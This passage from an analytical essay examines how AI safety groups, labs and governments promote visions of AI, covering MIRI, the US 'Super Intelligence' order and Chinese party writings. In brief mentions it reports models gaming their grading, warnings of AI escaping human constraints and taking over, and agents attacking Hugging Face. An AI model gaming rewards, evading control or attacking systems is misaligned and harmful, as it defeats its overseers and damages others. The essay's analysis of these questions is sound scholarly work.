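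Perhaps the warning implies a desired future in which AI is powerful and safe. This was the early MIRI's stated plan. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that their mission was to ensure that friendly AI came before the unfriendly kind. He recalls that they thought they might build it themselves, well ahead of any other group. That plan was at least as ambitious as anything Endy promised for biology. Open Philanthropy likewise expected in 2017 that progress in AI would be good for society on the whole, which is one reason it could support a company trying to speed that progress up.

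MIRI's hopes have since become more modest. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses MIRI's recent statement *The Problem*, in which safety and survival are the ultimate goals and any better future depends on achieving them first. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has written a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in March 2026 he spoke at a San Francisco protest against the race to build AGI.

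"Safe AI" poorly describes what people trying to stop AGI development want. They presumably want a world in which governments have agreed not to build AGI and can catch anyone who tries. This is a social order that its supporters find desirable, but Jasanoff's definition also requires that science and technology bring the order about and that the order support their advance. Enforcing a ban would require some technology, such as the "off switch" in MIRI's proposals, but a treaty that halts a line of research hardly supports its advance.

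The alternative is to widen the concept to include feared futures. This would be closer to what the communities spend most of their time on, and it would include the protesters without having to argue about what they secretly hope for. But it would also put people with opposite aims under one label. Karnofsky on OpenAI's board in 2017 and a demonstrator outside Anthropic's office in 2026 fear the same event, but Karnofsky was helping to fund a company that builds AGI and the demonstrator wants such companies to stop. ETC Group, which campaigned against synthetic biology, would also count as a vanguard, as would almost any small group that opposes a new technology.

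It seems better to keep the word "desirable" and ask what each faction would set up if it won. By that test, MIRI in 2011 and Open Philanthropy in 2017 had a vanguard vision of safe AGI. The people who want AGI stopped fit more easily into the phase Jasanoff calls resistance. They could still become a vanguard if they worked out in some detail how a society without AGI should use science and technology, and organised to create that society.

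### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare MIRI's statement with two texts from groups that reject its priorities. One is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who represents the accelerationists, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The other is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which represents critical scholars concerned with harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and racial bias. They compare what each text says about four things: the future, its social order and values, the role of science and technology, and how far people can still change the outcome.

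MIRI argues that whoever controls a superintelligence gains only a brief advantage, after which the system itself holds the power and everyone loses. Andreessen expects intelligence, energy and abundance to reinforce one another. He presents entrepreneurs as heroes and regulators as obstacles, and believes more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

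Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as more or less fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider. This fits Andreessen better than the others. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's own reading, DAIR's text describes AI as something people can reshape or reject, and MIRI asks for a halt, which would be pointless if nothing could prevent AGI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also rely on one text per camp, and one of the three is an individual's work. They call the three visions imaginaries, but a manifesto is not evidence that a vision is collectively held or that institutions have stabilised it. "Vanguard vision" would be a safer term, if the groups qualify.

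MIRI qualifies as a vanguard in Hilgartner's sense if the future it wants counts as a vision. Andreessen's camp is small and purposeful, but its central belief, that technology and markets make everyone better off, is old and widely held. It is a vanguard only in its more extreme claims, such as that regulating AI threatens progress. DAIR promotes a desirable future that most institutions have not accepted, and deliberately works towards it. It makes little claim to see further ahead than others, since its case depends on what is happening now to people whom developers ignore. But foresight is the loosest of the tests drawn from Hilgartner, so DAIR may fit his definition better than Andreessen's camp does.

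These three camps disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI, whereas the rivals in synthetic biology agreed that people should engineer organisms but disagreed about who should own the parts.

### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

Critics often recount the history of these communities to discredit the warning. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists through Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom to EA donors, and attributes its spread to a wealthy movement's funding and political access rather than to broad agreement among experts. Open Philanthropy's grants support the claim about funding. The communities can answer that none of this makes the warning false. Similarly, a small group at MIT promoted BioBricks, but finding out whether a BioBrick detects arsenic still requires putting it in a microbe.

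Origins do matter when a single funder has paid for much of a field, because agreement among its members is then weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Karnofsky's decision to trust arguments that were popular among effective altruists is open to this criticism, and so is optimism that the industry pays for. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million.

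Christiano's warning is a good test because a critic could connect him to most of the network. He advised Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky in 2017. He argues that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can check this reasoning without considering his connections. His takeover forecast is harder to check, because if no takeover has happened by November 2029, the risk may still have been high, or people may have heeded the warning.

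Members of these communities also disagree with each other. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired many effective altruists, has expressed reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the leadership's interest in existential risk perhaps felt "out of touch" with the rest of EA. Another interviewee, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was sympathetic to longtermism, the view that the distant future should count for much more in today's decisions. He still hoped that it was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

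A newer dispute is about whether to involve the public. For years, people in AI safety preferred dealing with researchers, executives and officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey in which 17 prominent figures in the field named excessive theorising and insularity among its big mistakes. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants an alliance with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. Yudkowsky and Soares have also turned to public outreach, and met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026.

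The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement would end up dropping existential risk, its intended focus. Synthetic biology provides a precedent, since the British government took up the field's promise of economic growth but left out the free biological parts. It may be some time before anyone can tell whether Leicht is right about AI, because the protest where Soares spoke drew a couple of hundred people at most.

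## Whether governments and publics have adopted these visions

Adoption of a vision can be divided into three degrees. In the weakest, officials use the promoting group's words. In the second, the vision leads a government to spend money or write rules that it otherwise would not have. In the strongest, stabilisation, institutions sustain the vision without its promoters. This scale is useful for AI because each degree needs different evidence, though it is not Hilgartner's.

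Speeches and websites can show that officials use a word, but researchers also have to check that officials mean what its promoters meant. To show that policy follows a vision, researchers need a decision that required someone to give something up, and a reason to think it would have gone differently without the vision. It takes years to show that a vision has stabilised. The best evidence is a budget, law or office that remains after the people who wanted it have left. British public investment in synthetic biology, for example, continued after the government changed in 2010.

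### The visions governments already had

Several governments had their own visions of AI before AGI entered official language. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared 14 official documents that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2017 and 2021. They looked for common themes and worked out how these formed a story.

The story was much the same in all four countries. It presented AI as a revolution that would arrive whatever anyone did. Other countries were racing to exploit it, so a country that hesitated would lose wealth and security. Nobody knew quite what would follow, so the nation needed leaders to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that leaders can't do much steering if the technology's course is already fixed.

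These documents appeared three to seven years before Altman's essay on the Intelligence Age, so a minister who calls AI inevitable today may not have got the idea from an AGI lab. The labs could have had some influence earlier, since DeepMind and OpenAI already existed, and Bareis and Katzenbach cite research showing that business figures dominated press coverage of AI. But governments and labs may both have inherited an older way of talking about technology, which Bareis and Katzenbach trace to nineteenth-century railways.

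The four governments wanted different futures, none of which depended on a machine that could do most intellectual work. Germany concentrated on manufacturing and promised its citizens self-determination. President Macron of France spoke of a moral duty to keep technology from becoming a means of authoritarian control, and the French strategy favoured medicine and clean transport. The first Trump administration presented AI as a patriotic achievement of free markets. China's 2017 plan included systems that would detect changes in the public's psychology early and help maintain "social stability".

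Bareis and Katzenbach argue that state funding locks countries into the path they have chosen. Policy documents are better evidence of what governments intend than of lock-in, but they do show some continuity in the United States, where the Biden administration in 2021 tied American prosperity to technological leadership, much as the Trump administration had.

An official strategy is evidence of a government's vision for AI, but not of a whole nation's. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people with a stake in AI in the United States, China and Germany, and found competing visions within each country.

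### A new word for AI in the United States

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He later called people who kept using the old term "the enemy". AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump's order instead gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so it would include a spam filter.

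The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), advised clients that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the new terminology could also change which systems a law applies to.

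Officials who adopt the word "superintelligence" after it has lost its meaning may not have adopted the vision behind it. One test is whether changing the word back would change anything else in the policy. It would not change the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery. When Trump launched it in November 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) described it as an effort to use artificial intelligence. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now presents the same programme as the nation's flagship "SI-for-Science initiative".

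The order's preamble also claims that today's systems go far beyond what people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and are bringing in a new era. This resembles Altman's promise of an Intelligence Age, but without the hypothetical machine that "superintelligence" used to mean. The preamble also mostly omits the danger, although Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the renaming as an attempt to rebrand AI while others were calling for limits on its development.

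The order therefore adopts the word and some of its glamour, but hardly the concept, since the federal government's new vocabulary applies the word even to spam filters. Some of Trump's opponents use it in a sense closer to the labs'. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who expects Congress to reserve "SI" for a leading model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence.

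Even the new usage isn't firmly established. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen AI supply chains, describes it as a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

### Voluntary promises by six companies

On the day of the order, Trump also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", and Trump described it as "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for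 technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord is better evidence than the change of vocabulary that policy is following a vision, because companies are expected to act under it. But it is less clear whose vision that is. The accord's outside checks on dangerous models address a worry that rationalists and effective altruists had long before most officials did, but it also lets companies build quickly and police themselves, which suits the labs. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

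The accord also fits what American officials wanted before most of them had heard of AGI. In 2018 Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser at the White House, said the government would remove barriers to AI "wherever and whenever we can". Kratsios is now the science adviser and has to draft the definition of Super Intelligence. In September 2026 he argued at the UN Security Council against new international structures that could hold innovation back. His position has changed little in eight years, so the labs may not have needed to persuade him.

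These visions have stabilised most where their aims least resemble AGI. The Genesis Mission is based in the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, and a later president could keep it under another name. Like the AI labs, it aims to speed up discovery, but it doesn't need AGI to be useful. The task force that negotiated the auditing dates consists mainly of Trump's appointees, and a new administration could dissolve it. The companies could abandon their voluntary promises even sooner.

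### Loss of control in a Chinese party journal

In China, officials have taken up more of the warning. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", it says, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

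The idea that a rapidly improving AI might acquire its own goals is the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom spread in English. That suggests borrowing, but the wording is ambiguous. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

Much of the essay continues an older Chinese vision. It opens by describing AI as a "strategic technology" (a term the 2017 plan also used) that is leading a new industrial revolution. The warning about survival is one sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then turns to poor countries' lack of computing power and to export controls, which the essay blames on unnamed countries. The proposed remedies follow a speech Xi Jinping gave in July.

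Another article on *Qiushi*'s website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), calls for safety red lines and for keeping AI "always under human control". It proposes technical monitoring of AI, early warnings and emergency responses. In 2017 China's planners had wanted to apply similar methods to society, using AI to monitor it and give early warning of unrest.

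The Chinese texts therefore appear to give a borrowed fear a small place in a vision that China already had. Austria's reworking of nuclear energy to suit its self-image is a fair comparison. Firmer evidence would have to come from the drafters, who could say what they had read and whom they had consulted.

The essay also doesn't establish that policy has changed. According to jacquesthibs, some may read it as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing AI down. In the same month, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Trump's treasury secretary said the two had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, but China's record of the meeting contained little detail.

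### Persuasion or events

These governments may have reacted to what AI systems did, without anyone having to persuade them. Basu presents the September accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found in its "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part. Qing Yuan also mentions attacks in 2026 in which criminals used AI against city water and power systems.

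Timing can partly test this explanation. Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI in June, before the Hugging Face attack in July. The order asked for government access to advanced models a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In China, the main party newspaper interviewed the AI researcher Zeng Yi about superintelligence in January, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). The attack therefore cannot explain either the order or the interview. Earlier advances in what models could do may have prompted the order, since it already addressed fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

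Drafts of a policy can reveal more than dates about whether persuasion or events shaped it. An earlier version of the June order asked for 90 days of access rather than a month. Someone evidently argued for a shorter period, and Defense One calls the signed version friendlier to business. Records of meetings and companies' comments could show who. If a provision appeared in a lab's or campaign group's proposal before it appeared in a government draft, that would be evidence of persuasion. An incident report attached to the first draft would support the view that events mattered more.

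Officials' previous jobs are a further clue. If the officials who wrote the rules had come from the labs, or from organisations funded by EA donors, the promoters would have had a direct route into government. Kratsios's career suggests continuity instead, but he is only one official.

Events alone cannot explain why governments responded so differently. After the same summer, Trump renamed the technology and relied on voluntary promises, while Chinese party writers called for a global system centred on the United Nations. Each response resembles what that government wanted from AI before 2026. Persuasion alone does not easily explain the timing, because Yudkowsky's institute had been warning about AI since the mid-2000s and most of these official steps came in a single year. Most plausibly, events largely determined when governments acted, and older national visions shaped what they did.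 The labs and the communities that warned about them supplied some of the vocabulary.

AI's promoters are also hard to separate from the events that influence governments. OpenAI promotes AGI, and its agents carried out the attack that alarmed officials. A lab can therefore change a government's views by accident, in a direction the lab may not like.

### What people can picture

A government can take up a vision that its citizens do not share. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked at whether ordinary people can imagine a good future with AI. They interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before generative AI became widespread, and half in 2024–25, after it had. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however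 unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

Students readily described bad futures, such as machine dictatorships and wars against robots, and many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a film as shorthand, expecting the interviewer to know the rest. Only 15 of the 60 said that they liked science fiction, so these images had reached people who did not care for the genre. The students' descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student made the generic prediction that healthcare and education would be "much better" and every country more secure.

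Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures, not to a lack of desire for such futures. The students thought milder versions of the problems in the films could occur, but they did not treat the films as forecasts.

The gap suggests that the labs' vision had not reached these students in any detail. Altman's and Amodei's essays came out just as the second round of interviews began, so they had little time to spread. A vivid fear of AI also does not mean that people have adopted the rationalists' warning. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, sixteen years before Yudkowsky's institute opened, and a student who pictures armed robots may never have heard of the alignment problem.

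Sixty students in one city cannot show how common the gap is, and young, educated people may fear AI less than others do. Vicsek and Pinter also did not set out to measure whether people want AGI. A survey could measure this if it explained what AGI means and asked whether companies should build it, separately from whether respondents use chatbots or think AGI is coming. In the United States, researchers would now also have to explain that "superintelligence" does not refer to existing AI tools such as spam filters.
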